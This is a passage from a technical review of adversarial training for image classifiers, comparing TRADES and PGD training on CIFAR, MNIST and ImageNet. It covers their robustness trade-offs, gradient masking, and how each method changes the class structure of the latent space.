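1. **Small offset.** It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value.
2. **Attack.** It takes the same steps as the PGD attack, but to raise the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions instead of the cross-entropy with the label.
3. **Weight update.** It changes the weights to lower the clean loss plus β times the penalty.

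On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ε = 0.031, almost exactly 8/255, and ten steps of size 0.007.

The offset is necessary because the attack's loss compares the model's predictions for x′ and the clean image x. At x′ = x the two predictions agree, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. A signed step would then leave the attack at the clean image. PGD training doesn't have this problem, since the cross-entropy with the true label usually has a non-zero gradient at the clean image. Its random start is also much larger than the TRADES offset, which is typically only about 3% of ε, according to *Torchattacks*, a library of attacks (Kim, 2020).

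In the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, this offset can determine whether the TRADES attack finds an adversarial example. The classifier's score for the image (0.3, 0.2) is 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.599 for the correct class. With ε = 0.15, an attacker can move the score anywhere from −0.05 to 0.85. PGD always lowers it, because it uses the label to find which direction makes the prediction worse. The TRADES attack moves the score away from 0.4 in whichever direction the offset pointed, towards a local maximum of the divergence at either end of the range. At −0.05, the image is misclassified and the divergence is 0.025. At 0.85, the classifier is more confident in the correct class and the divergence is 0.023.

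### The two losses on one image

Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct. The network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the clean image and (0.6, 0.4) for the attacked image. For simplicity, suppose both methods find the same attacked image.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PGD loss | −log 0.6 | 0.511 |
| TRADES clean loss | −log 0.9 | 0.105 |
| TRADES penalty | 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) | 0.226 |
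| TRADES total, β = 1 | 0.105 + 0.226 | 0.33 |
| TRADES total, β = 6 | 0.105 + 6 × 0.226 | 1.46 |

PGD training compares the network's prediction on the attacked image with the label. TRADES compares the prediction on the clean image with the label, and adds a penalty for the difference between the clean and attacked predictions. Training can lower this penalty by moving either prediction toward the other. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) splits the gradient of the penalty into two parts, one for each prediction.

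The part of the penalty that acts on the clean prediction can outweigh the clean loss. The clean loss pushes the difference between the clean image's two class scores up with a gradient of size 0.10, while the penalty pushes it down with a gradient of size 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.97 at β = 6. On its own, this image would therefore make the network less confident about the clean copy even at β = 1. The actual update is more complicated because the network uses the same weights for both copies, but the calculation shows how the penalty can work against clean accuracy.

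The TRADES penalty does not use the label. If the second class were correct, the clean prediction (0.9, 0.1) would be wrong, but the penalty would still be 0.226 and move the attacked prediction toward (0.9, 0.1). Only the clean loss, now 2.303, would train the network to predict the correct class. PGD training would instead directly raise the probability of the correct class on the attacked image.

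The TRADES penalty ignores the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images, as Zhang and colleagues point out. It does not directly constrain where clean images lie relative to one another in the latent space.

### What does the clean loss change in training?

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared TRADES and PGD training on CIFAR-10 training images with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising each image. TRADES with β = 6 reached nearly 100% training accuracy on both clean and attacked images. PGD training failed to converge, and changing the network, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or ε did not help. With the true labels, both methods fitted the training set almost perfectly.

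Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the clean loss in TRADES. In the first 25 epochs of TRADES training on random labels, clean accuracy began to rise while robust accuracy did not, so the network memorised the clean images before it learned to resist the attacks. PGD training has to do both at once. Its gradient changes abruptly when the weights change slightly, because the worst attack changes too.

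To test this explanation, they started PGD training with only the loss on clean images and gradually shifted the weight to the loss on attacked images. PGD training then also fitted the random labels. The networks therefore already had enough capacity, and starting with the clean images made the labels easier to fit.

### How β changes accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with values of β from 0.1 to 5 and tested it with 20-step PGD. The last column of these selected results gives the boundary error, which is the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy under attack.

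| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As β grows, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3, while raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 1.0 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, the same range of β raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because digits are easier to classify.

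With a larger network, WRN-34-10, TRADES reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at β = 1, and 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy at β = 6. Under the same attack, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.04% robust accuracy. TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. Attackers in the challenge could see only the predicted labels.

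Croce and Hein later tested the β = 6 network with AutoAttack, a stronger attack, and found a robust accuracy of 53.08%, 3.35 points below the published figure for TRADES. The network of Mądry and colleagues dropped by a similar 3.00 points, so TRADES kept its lead of about nine points.

However, much of that lead may have come from stopping training early. According to *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, the TRADES code lowered the learning rate at epoch 75 and ended training at epoch 76, just before robust overfitting sets in. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to convergence, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Their own PGD-trained network, also stopped early, has 85.34% clean accuracy and 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, both slightly better than TRADES.

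Song and colleagues trained both methods on the same networks, with ε = 0.03 and β = 6 for TRADES, and still found a difference:

| Dataset | PGD training: clean / robust (PGD) | TRADES: clean / robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (96 × 96 pixels, 5,000 training images) | 67.05% / 30.00% | 65.24% / 38.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.96% / 46.19% | 80.35% / 50.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.86% / 23.32% | 52.13% / 27.26% |

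TRADES was more robust than PGD training under all three attacks tested, but on CIFAR-100 its lead shrank from 3.9 points under PGD to 1.8 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. The tests did not include AutoAttack. These comparisons support TRADES more clearly as a way to choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy than as a source of extra robustness.

### When TRADES overstates its robustness

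In some training runs, TRADES produces a network that only appears robust. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with β = 3, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs gave these results:

| Run | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
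| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network has higher accuracy on clean images and under PGD, but only about half the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should normally be weaker than a gradient-based attack. Here it is much stronger, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Researchers can easily select the masked network by mistake, because they often use accuracy under PGD to choose which weights to keep.

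Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, they counted:

| β | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 runs | 10 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

Smaller batches and higher learning rates also made instability more likely. With batches of 128 on CIFAR-100, all ten runs at β = 3 were unstable, and so was one of the ten at β = 6. Lowering the learning rate during training did not eliminate the instability at β = 1, where average accuracy was 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

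The original CIFAR-10 result at β = 6 appears reliable, since AutoAttack confirmed most of its robustness. The original results at low β are less certain. Zhang and colleagues tested those models only with PGD and used batches of 128, so gradient masking may have inflated some of the figures.

Li and colleagues attribute the gradient masking to the KL penalty. The attack increases the difference between the clean and attacked predictions, while the weight update reduces it, and neither uses the label. Training can lower the penalty by making the network's loss surface so jagged that gradient steps no longer find large differences. In the run they studied closely, accuracy on attacked training images briefly rose above accuracy on clean ones, as it does in networks trained on single-step attacks. When the masking began, the gradient of the KL term spiked while that of the clean loss stayed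 fairly steady. An earlier method, adversarial logit pairing, also penalised differences between clean and attacked outputs, and researchers abandoned it because of gradient masking.

Some runs recovered on their own after one unusually large weight update, so Li and colleagues trigger such updates deliberately. After each epoch, they estimate from the gradient how much further the attack could have raised the loss. If the estimate is too high, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch to provoke a large update. They never keep weights from an epoch where the estimate was too high. On the seeds that had been unstable, this method raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs. A simpler precaution is to use β = 6 and run Square Attack before trusting the result.

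### Many classes

In *THAT*, Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found that TRADES training was unstable on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and did not converge. They note that the tightness result covers only two classes, and they attribute the problem to the KL penalty, which adds up a term for every class, including hundreds to which the network assigns very low probabilities. Each term has qᵢ, the probability of class i on the attacked image, in its denominator, so the penalty is most sensitive where qᵢ is close to zero.

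Suppose the clean prediction gives 0.9 to one class and about 0.0001 to each of the other 999. If an attack cuts each of these small probabilities to a tenth, their terms add about 0.23 to the penalty, as much as the whole penalty in the two-class example, even though the network has only become more certain of the same answer. Each term is weighted by pᵢ, so the unlikely classes would matter much less if the clean prediction were almost certain and their total probability were far below the 0.1 in this example.

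Wu and colleagues' alternative compares latent representations instead of class probabilities. It pulls the attacked image's representation toward the one a separate, fixed network gives the clean copy, and pushes it away from those of other images. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this method reached 53.29% clean accuracy, compared with 50.81% for PGD training, and 39.59% accuracy under a 1,000-step attack, compared with 37.74%. The attacks aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes them easier to resist than attacks that succeed by causing any error.

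Other researchers have kept the KL penalty but modified it. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* adds information about each class as a whole, so that the penalty depends less on individual images, and reports what was then the best robustness on RobustBench. Researchers also still use the original form. For example, *SORA* uses TRADES as a baseline, with the KL penalty, ten attack steps and β = 6.

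## What happens to the class structure of clean images in the latent space?

Neither PGD training nor TRADES directly controls how clean images are arranged in the latent space, so researchers have to measure the arrangement after training. Plots and neighbour tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 suggest that the classes become less well separated, but both kinds of evidence can miss parts of the class structure.

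### What PCA and t-SNE plots can show

A representation of 640 numbers can't be plotted directly, so researchers reduce it to two numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by projecting the representations onto a plane. The plane's first axis is the direction in which the representations vary most, and its second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation.

A projection never moves two points farther apart, so a gap between classes in a PCA plot also exists in the latent space. Classes that overlap in the plot may still be separate in the latent space, because they may differ in a direction that the plot leaves out. If the centres of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were all equally far apart, they would span nine dimensions, and a two-dimensional plot could show only two-ninths of the variation between them.

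The other common method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), tries to keep neighbours together:

1. For each image, it turns the distances to all other images into probabilities, with higher probabilities for closer images. It adjusts the scale separately for each image, so that every image has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses.
2. It places the images on a plane and computes similar probabilities from their distances there.
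3. It moves the points to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

The gaps between clusters in a t-SNE plot do not reliably measure distances in the latent space. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged, because the constant cancels out in the first step of t-SNE. Suppose images of the same class are 1 apart and images of different classes are 3 apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, gives 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. Images of different classes are now only 4% farther apart than images of the same class, instead of three times as far apart, but t-SNE can draw the same clusters.

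A t-SNE plot can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues took data whose two clusters t-SNE had shown correctly and added a single point at the centre, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. However, earlier theorems prove that t-SNE does show clusters that are round and far enough apart. If the classes are separate in one network's plot and merge in another's, this suggests that the neighbourhoods in their latent spaces differ, but the width of the gaps is a poor measure of how much.

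### Neighbour accuracy

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) accuracy measures whether nearby representations share a class, without reducing them to two dimensions. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) describes a procedure that freezes the trained network, stores the latent representations of the training images, and finds the k stored representations nearest to that of each test image. The prediction is the most common label among those k. If k = 5 and the neighbours are three dogs and two cats, the prediction is "dog".

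This score depends only on which images are nearest, not on how much nearer they are. In the example above, adding 100 to the squared distances doesn't change the order of any image's neighbours, so k-NN accuracy stays the same. It can show that the neighbours have the right labels, but not that the classes are far apart.

k-NN accuracy also largely measures the same thing as ordinary accuracy. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) replaced the last layer of several networks with a k-NN classifier (k = 50) on the penultimate layer's features and got results similar to the original classifiers'. A fall in k-NN accuracy is therefore not independent evidence of harm. It does help locate the problem, because it shows that the classes are already mixed in the penultimate layer and that the last layer isn't the only cause.

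### Evidence from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Mi and colleagues made t-SNE plots of the penultimate layer for all ten CIFAR-10 classes and for ten randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes. In the standard network, clean images form clear clusters and attacked images lie apart from them. In a network trained with TRADES at β = 6, clean and attacked images lie together, but the classes are less distinct. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy falls from 77.39% with standard training to 56.50% with TRADES, while accuracy under 20-step PGD rises from 0.00% to 30.93%.

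These plots agree with earlier ones. *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Feature Separability* (2022) compared a standard network with networks trained by PGD training, TRADES and MART, a variant that gives more weight to misclassified images. All three methods produced looser, less separated classes than standard training, for both clean and attacked images.

Mi and colleagues then measured k-NN accuracy on CIFAR-100 for TRADES networks with β from 1 to 6. For every k they tried, from 5 to 50, accuracy fell as β grew.

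However, this score pools clean and attacked images, both in the test set and among the stored neighbours, so it doesn't measure the structure of clean images separately. Robust accuracy usually rises with β in this range, as Zhang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, so the clean images probably account for most of the fall in the score, although the published curves can't confirm this.

The *Supplementary Material for Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* (2024) gives separate scores for clean and attacked test images, with k = 30 and β = 6 for TRADES:

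| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | k-NN accuracy, clean | Accuracy under PGD | k-NN accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.46% | 94.94% | 0.00% | not given |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 86.69% | 86.51% | 53.45% | 53.94% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.42% | 85.58% | 56.59% | 56.73% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 77.39% | 77.07% | 0.00% | not given |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 60.44% | 57.17% | 28.06% | 31.32% |
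| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 56.50% | 52.57% | 30.93% | 32.17% |

Adversarial training leaves clean images less well grouped by class in the latent space. On CIFAR-100, TRADES lowers clean k-NN accuracy by 24.5 points, slightly more than the 20.9-point drop in clean accuracy. But every k-NN score in the table is within four points of the corresponding ordinary accuracy, so the k-NN scores add little information.

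The comparison also mixes two architectures. The standard network is a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and 512 numbers in its latent representation, while the adversarially trained networks are WideResNet-34-10s with 48 million weights and 640 numbers. The difference in architecture doesn't explain the gap in clean accuracy, because a standard WideResNet-34-10 reaches 78.11% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than the ResNet-18. But the supplement gives no k-NN score for that network, so the effect of architecture on the neighbourhoods is unknown. The comparison across values of β avoids this problem because all of those networks are adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10s.

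Mi and colleagues quoted the TRADES accuracies from another paper, and their own TRADES run reached 57.99% clean accuracy rather than the quoted 56.50%. They also used a single random seed throughout. Neither of these smaller weaknesses could plausibly explain a 20-point difference, but small differences between methods in the table may be noise.

*Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) found a similar drawback with k-NN classifiers. Those built on adversarially trained networks were consistently more robust than those built on standard networks, but less accurate on clean images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) attributes less of the problem to adversarial training. It compared distances between training and test images in the latent space and found poorly aligned classes after both standard and adversarial training.

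### Do attacked images pull clean ones out of place?

Mi and colleagues propose an explanation for the disorder. In a standard network, an attack moves an image's representation far from its true class, while the clean image's representation stays close to it. Adversarial training brings the two representations together, which moves the attacked image back toward its class but also moves the clean image away from it.

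Suppose dogs cluster around 0 on a line and cats around 10, and an attack moves one dog from 0 to 8. If training brings the clean and attacked copies of that dog to 4, the attacked copy is now on the dogs' side of the midpoint. The clean copy stays on that side but is much closer to the cats than before.

This fits TRADES well, since its penalty also moves clean predictions toward attacked ones. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because PGD training has no such penalty and still lowers clean k-NN accuracy by 19.9 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 24.5 for TRADES, and by 8.4 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.4. A network that has to give the clean and attacked copies of an image the same label may place them close together even without the penalty, but Mi and colleagues compared finished networks and did not follow individual images through training.

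The link between disorder and lost accuracy is also a correlation. Raising β changes the whole network, so a single change could both increase disorder and reduce accuracy. For example, the network might stop using details that help distinguish classes but that an attacker can easily change. Mi and colleagues' remedy, TRAIN, is better evidence for a causal link because it preserves the neighbour relations of a standard network and recovers some of the lost clean accuracy.

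### Spread within classes and distance between them

k-NN accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between classes, so a distance-based measure can add information. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) uses a class-layout score, which is the mean distance between images of the same class divided by the mean distance between class centres. A lower score means the classes are tighter relative to the distance between them.

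Imagine a latent space with two dimensions, two cats and two dogs:

| Arrangement | Cats | Dogs | Within-class distance | Distance between centres | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | (0, 0), (0, 2) | (4, 0), (4, 2) | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Stretched | (0, 0), (0, 6) | (4, 0), (4, 6) | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |

Each cat's nearest neighbour is the other cat in the compact arrangement but a dog in the stretched one, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would get every image in the stretched arrangement wrong. But the vertical line halfway between the classes separates them in both arrangements, with the same gap on either side. The score can therefore get three times worse without affecting a linear classifier, if the extra spread runs parallel to the boundary.

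Rajput trained a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10. He compared standard training with PGD training at ε = 4/255 and with virtual adversarial training (VAT), which penalises changes in the prediction under small attacks. He also estimated the Jacobian norm, which describes how strongly the latent representation responds to tiny changes in the input. He moved the input by 0.01 in each of 50 directions, measured how far the representation moved, and divided by 0.01.

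| Measurement | Standard | PGD training | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 34.58 | 2.99 | 5.01 |
| Class-layout score, clean | 1.093 | 1.353 | 1.276 |
| Class-layout score, noise of 0.1 | 1.584 | 1.461 | 1.524 |
| Class-layout score, noise of 0.2 | 2.468 | 1.892 | 2.037 |
| Linear-probe accuracy, clean | 68.2% | 67.3% | 78.75% |
| Linear-probe accuracy, noise of 0.1 | 52.4% | 63.8% | 67.6% |

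PGD training made the representation over ten times less sensitive to small changes to an image, but the classes of clean images became more spread out relative to the distance between them. Both can be true because the class-layout score compares different photographs, which differ by far more than ε.

Rajput's explanation is that PGD training reduces sensitivity in the directions an attack uses, but not necessarily evenly in all directions. The remaining sensitivity may then concentrate in other directions and distort the layout. His mathematical argument covers a simple linear model with Gaussian data, and he presents the transformer results as a test of its prediction, not as a proof for deep networks. Scale may also contribute. If every latent representation shrank to a tenth of its size, the Jacobian norm would fall tenfold, but the class-layout score would stay the same.

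A worse class-layout score doesn't always mean a less useful representation. PGD training worsened the score but lowered the accuracy of a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen representation, by only 0.9 points. VAT also worsened the score, but it raised probe accuracy by more than ten points.

Two common measures did not show the change in layout. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among images in two networks, and a value of 1 means the patterns match. It was 0.91 between the standard and PGD-trained networks. The estimated intrinsic dimension rose only slightly, from 42.3 to 44.1. Both results come from an earlier run of the experiment, and Rajput did not repeat them with the other measurements.

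PGD training gave this network a looser class layout, but this disadvantage also disappears when the images are noisy enough. With Gaussian noise of 0.05, the network's class-layout score is still worse than the standard network's (1.372 versus 1.215), but at 0.1 and above it is better.

In Rajput's small experiment, the standard transformer reached only about 70% clean accuracy, compared with 94% for the standard ResNet-18 in Mi and colleagues' study. The attack limit was half the usual one for CIFAR-10. Rajput trained the PGD network with three seeds, whose scores varied by about 0.02, but reported only one seed for standard training. He did not test TRADES.

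### Can overlap between classes be useful?

Some of the overlap may come from features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) measured how much a network relies on such features. A feature's contribution to a class score is its value multiplied by its weight for that class. They averaged these contributions over the attacked test images of each class and compared the resulting lists between classes. The more similar two classes' lists are, the more those classes rely on the same features.

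In a ResNet trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, the classes grew more similar, sharing more features, until robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108. Their similarity then dropped sharply as robust overfitting set in.

Their explanation is that wheels help the network rule out the eight classes other than cars and trucks, even under attack. But wheels also raise the "truck" score for a picture of a car, which increases the training loss. Late in training, the network can reduce the loss further by dropping shared features and memorising training images. In one example, the most robust version of the network used the whole car, including a wheel, while the final version used only the roof and misclassified the attacked image.

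Experiments with softer labels from another network support this account. Such labels can give some probability to "truck" for a picture of a car, so they penalise shared features less. Wei and colleagues found that networks trained with these labels kept most of their shared features to the end of training and had less robust overfitting. However, they measured contributions to class scores on attacked images, not distances between clean ones. Their results show only that more overlap between classes is not always a sign of damage, not that the disorder in Mi and colleagues' plots is useful.

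Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, found that adversarial training had a drawback on clean images and a benefit under attack. They trained small networks, whose units act as gates that are either open or closed, to tell apart six pairs of MNIST digits. Each image opens certain paths through the network, and two images overlap if they open the same paths.

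On clean images, the two digits' paths overlapped more after PGD training than after standard training in all six pairs. For 1 and 7, the overlap was about seven times as large. With PGD training, however, attacked images of one digit overlapped less with clean images of the other in all six pairs, and less with attacked images of the other in four. PGD training therefore made clean digits somewhat less distinct but kept attacks from increasing the overlap much further.

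### Other recent measurements

Defences can also rank differently on latent measurements than on accuracy. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small MNIST networks, three with standard training and 45 with one of three single-step attacks at one of five strengths. They measured how often an attacked image's clean original was among the ten clean images nearest to it in the latent space. The defence that lost the least accuracy under its own attack had the lowest scores on this measure, falling to 0.30 at the highest strength.

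Much of this disagreement comes from unequal tests. At the same nominal ε, an undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 under the attack used to train and test the network that appeared to do best. Ismalej and colleagues also took their main measurements in a three-dimensional embedding, which, like other plots, can distort distances. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing on larger networks and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

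*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studied larger networks and estimated the dimension of their "perceptual manifolds", the sets of inputs that a network confidently assigns to each class. Among CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, and robust ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. Even in the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the manifolds had about 150 to 250 dimensions, depending on the estimator, compared with about 10 to 24 for natural images. The manifolds include inputs that look nothing like real photographs, so their dimension doesn't measure how well a network separates classes of clean images in its latent space.

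## In what ways does the latent representation become more stable or useful?

PGD training and TRADES both limit how much the network's output changes when an attacker alters an image, and by that standard the latent representation becomes more stable. Adversarial training also has effects that neither loss targets. For example, the learned features often work better on new tasks.

### Manifold capacity and width

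Manifold capacity measures how easily a linear layer can separate the classes. Suppose a latent space with N dimensions contains P manifolds, and each manifold gets one of two labels at random. When P is small relative to N, some hyperplane nearly always separates the two labels. The capacity α is the largest ratio P/N at which such a hyperplane still exists for most random labellings. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) gives a practical version, which projects the representations onto random subspaces, finds the smallest number of dimensions at which separation succeeds at least half the time, and divides the number of manifolds by that number.

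If every manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2, and it falls as the manifolds grow. Dapello and colleagues combine a manifold's radius R and effective dimension D into its width, κ = R√D. If the manifolds' centres lie in random positions, the width alone roughly determines the capacity:

1/α ≈ ∫ from −∞ to κ of (κ − t)² φ(t) dt

Here φ is the standard normal density. The formula gives these values:

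| Width | Capacity | Dimensions needed for 100 manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.52 | about 190 |
| 2 | 0.20 | about 500 |
| 3 | 0.10 | about 1,000 |

Capacity falls further when the centres are correlated, that is, when they lie in similar directions.

### How far the ε-ball spreads

Dapello and colleagues applied these measures to two ImageNet ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training at ε = 4/255. They made 50 altered copies of each of 100 test images, using FGSM from random starting points with a limit of 8/255, and measured the width of each image's cloud of copies at each layer. The clouds widened with depth only in the standard network. Random changes within the same limit gave similar results, so the adversarially trained network's stability is not specific to the attack.

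They also measured class manifolds, using 50 images from each of 50 classes. As the attack grew stronger, these manifolds widened fastest in the standard network and slowest in the adversarially trained one. On clean images, however, the adversarially trained network should have a lower capacity than the standard one, because it is less accurate on them and capacity in the penultimate layer closely followed accuracy across networks and attack strengths. This agrees with the lower neighbour accuracy that Mi and colleagues found.

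A network can also be robust without a stable ε-ball. Dapello and colleagues tested networks that add random noise in an early layer. These networks spread the ball out, but the noise also scatters the clean image's representation, and the two sets of representations overlap when the attack is weak.

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about stability in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Rajput also used, to measure the similarity between representations of clean and attacked images from CIFAR-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet. In standard networks, the representations were similar in the early layers, up to a third of the way through the network on the ImageNet subsets, but the similarity fell to near zero by the last layer. In networks trained with ten-step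 PGD, the clean and attacked representations were almost indistinguishable by CKA at every depth.

An attack can greatly reduce accuracy even when CKA is high. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.6% of clean test images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked ones. Cianfarani and colleagues acknowledge that CKA can miss the removal of directions that matter for accuracy. An attack may also push many images across a nearby decision boundary while moving them only slightly.

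The same study found a possible drawback. The layers of a standard network form blocks, and representations are more similar within a block than between blocks. As the training ε grew, these blocks became less distinct and even distant layers became more similar. Cianfarani and colleagues interpret this as a loss of specialisation, and suggest that a harder training task leaves the network with less spare capacity. Widening the network barely changed the pattern.

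They also found little similarity between standard and robust networks, unlike Rajput, whose small transformer and weaker training attack might explain the difference.

### Neural collapse under PGD training and TRADES

The clearest known difference between PGD training and TRADES in the latent space concerns neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho discovered in 2020. When standard training continues well after the network has fitted every training image, four things tend to happen in the penultimate layer:

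- The representations of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means become equally distant from their common centre, with equal angles between them.
- The weights of the last layer line up with the class means.
- The network predicts whichever class has the nearest mean.

The class means then form a regular simplex, the many-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from their centre, is −1/(C − 1), so the angle is 120° for three classes and 96.4° for ten. The simplex requires at least C − 1 dimensions (*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, 2026). CIFAR-10 needs nine, and the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 has 512.

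Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether the same structure appears under adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18 and an older design, VGG11, three times each, with 400 epochs per run. They used ε = 8/255 and ten attack steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with β = 6 for TRADES. Their main measure of collapse is the spread within classes relative to the spread between class means. This measure approaches zero as each class shrinks to a point.

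| Training | Clean training images | Attacked training images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Collapse | No collapse |
| PGD training | Collapse | Collapse, with more spread than clean images |
| TRADES | Little collapse; measures about 10 times higher than under PGD training | Little collapse; measures about 10 times higher than under PGD training |

In the standard networks, the attack destroyed the simplex, while Gaussian noise of a similar size hardly disturbed it. The representations of attacked images jumped from the mean of the true class to near another class's mean, rather than scattering at random, and deviated from the new mean's direction by only a small angle. Su and colleagues call this "cluster leaping".

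The PGD-trained networks reached 100% accuracy on both clean and attacked training images. The class means of the clean images formed a simplex, as did those of the attacked images, and the angle between matching means fell to almost zero, so the two simplices nearly coincided. A classifier that chose the nearest class mean was therefore also robust on the training images.

Both terms of the loss also fell towards zero in the TRADES networks, but their class means did not approach a simplex. The same difference appeared on CIFAR-100, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and with ℓ2 attacks. A network can therefore fit attacked images without collapse, and two networks can fit the same training set about equally well with very different latent geometry.

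Su and colleagues do not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that PGD training keeps pushing the model towards full confidence in the correct label for every attacked image, whereas the TRADES penalty falls to zero once the clean and attacked predictions match. The penalty can also lower the model's confidence on clean images, which would slow the shrinking of each class in latent space.

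These results are all for training images. On test images, standard training doesn't produce full collapse, and both forms of adversarial training were further from it. The networks were also trained for 400 epochs, far into robust overfitting. The simplex found under PGD training therefore doesn't contradict the mixed neighbourhoods that Mi and colleagues found among test images. In their CIFAR-10 results, PGD training and TRADES differed by less than one point in clean neighbour accuracy, so a large difference in collapse on training images may have little effect on new ones.

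### Stability and accuracy in 48 small networks

Ismalej and colleagues also measured displacement in their 45 adversarially trained and three standard MNIST networks. Displacement is the average distance between an image's clean and attacked representations, divided by the median distance between two clean images. A displacement of 0.2 means that an attack moves an image, on average, a fifth of the typical distance between two clean images.

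One of their three training attacks changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, with the largest change set to about ε. Networks trained on this attack did best under it but had the lowest neighbour scores. At the three highest strengths, they also had the largest average displacement of the three defences across all the attacks, at 0.095, 0.153 and 0.233.

As with the neighbour scores, much of this conflict comes from unequal attacks. FGSM changes nearly every pixel it can by the full ε, while the proportional attack changes most pixels far less. At ε = 8/255, the average ℓ2 length of the change was 0.67 for FGSM and 0.16 for the proportional attack. The conflict disappears when the networks face the same attack, as the results at the highest strength, 32/255, show:

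| Training | Accuracy lost under FGSM | Accuracy lost under the proportional attack | Displacement under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 points | 38.0 points | 0.414 |
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 10.2 points | 0.206 |
| Proportional attack | 72.1 points | 17.3 points | 0.300 |

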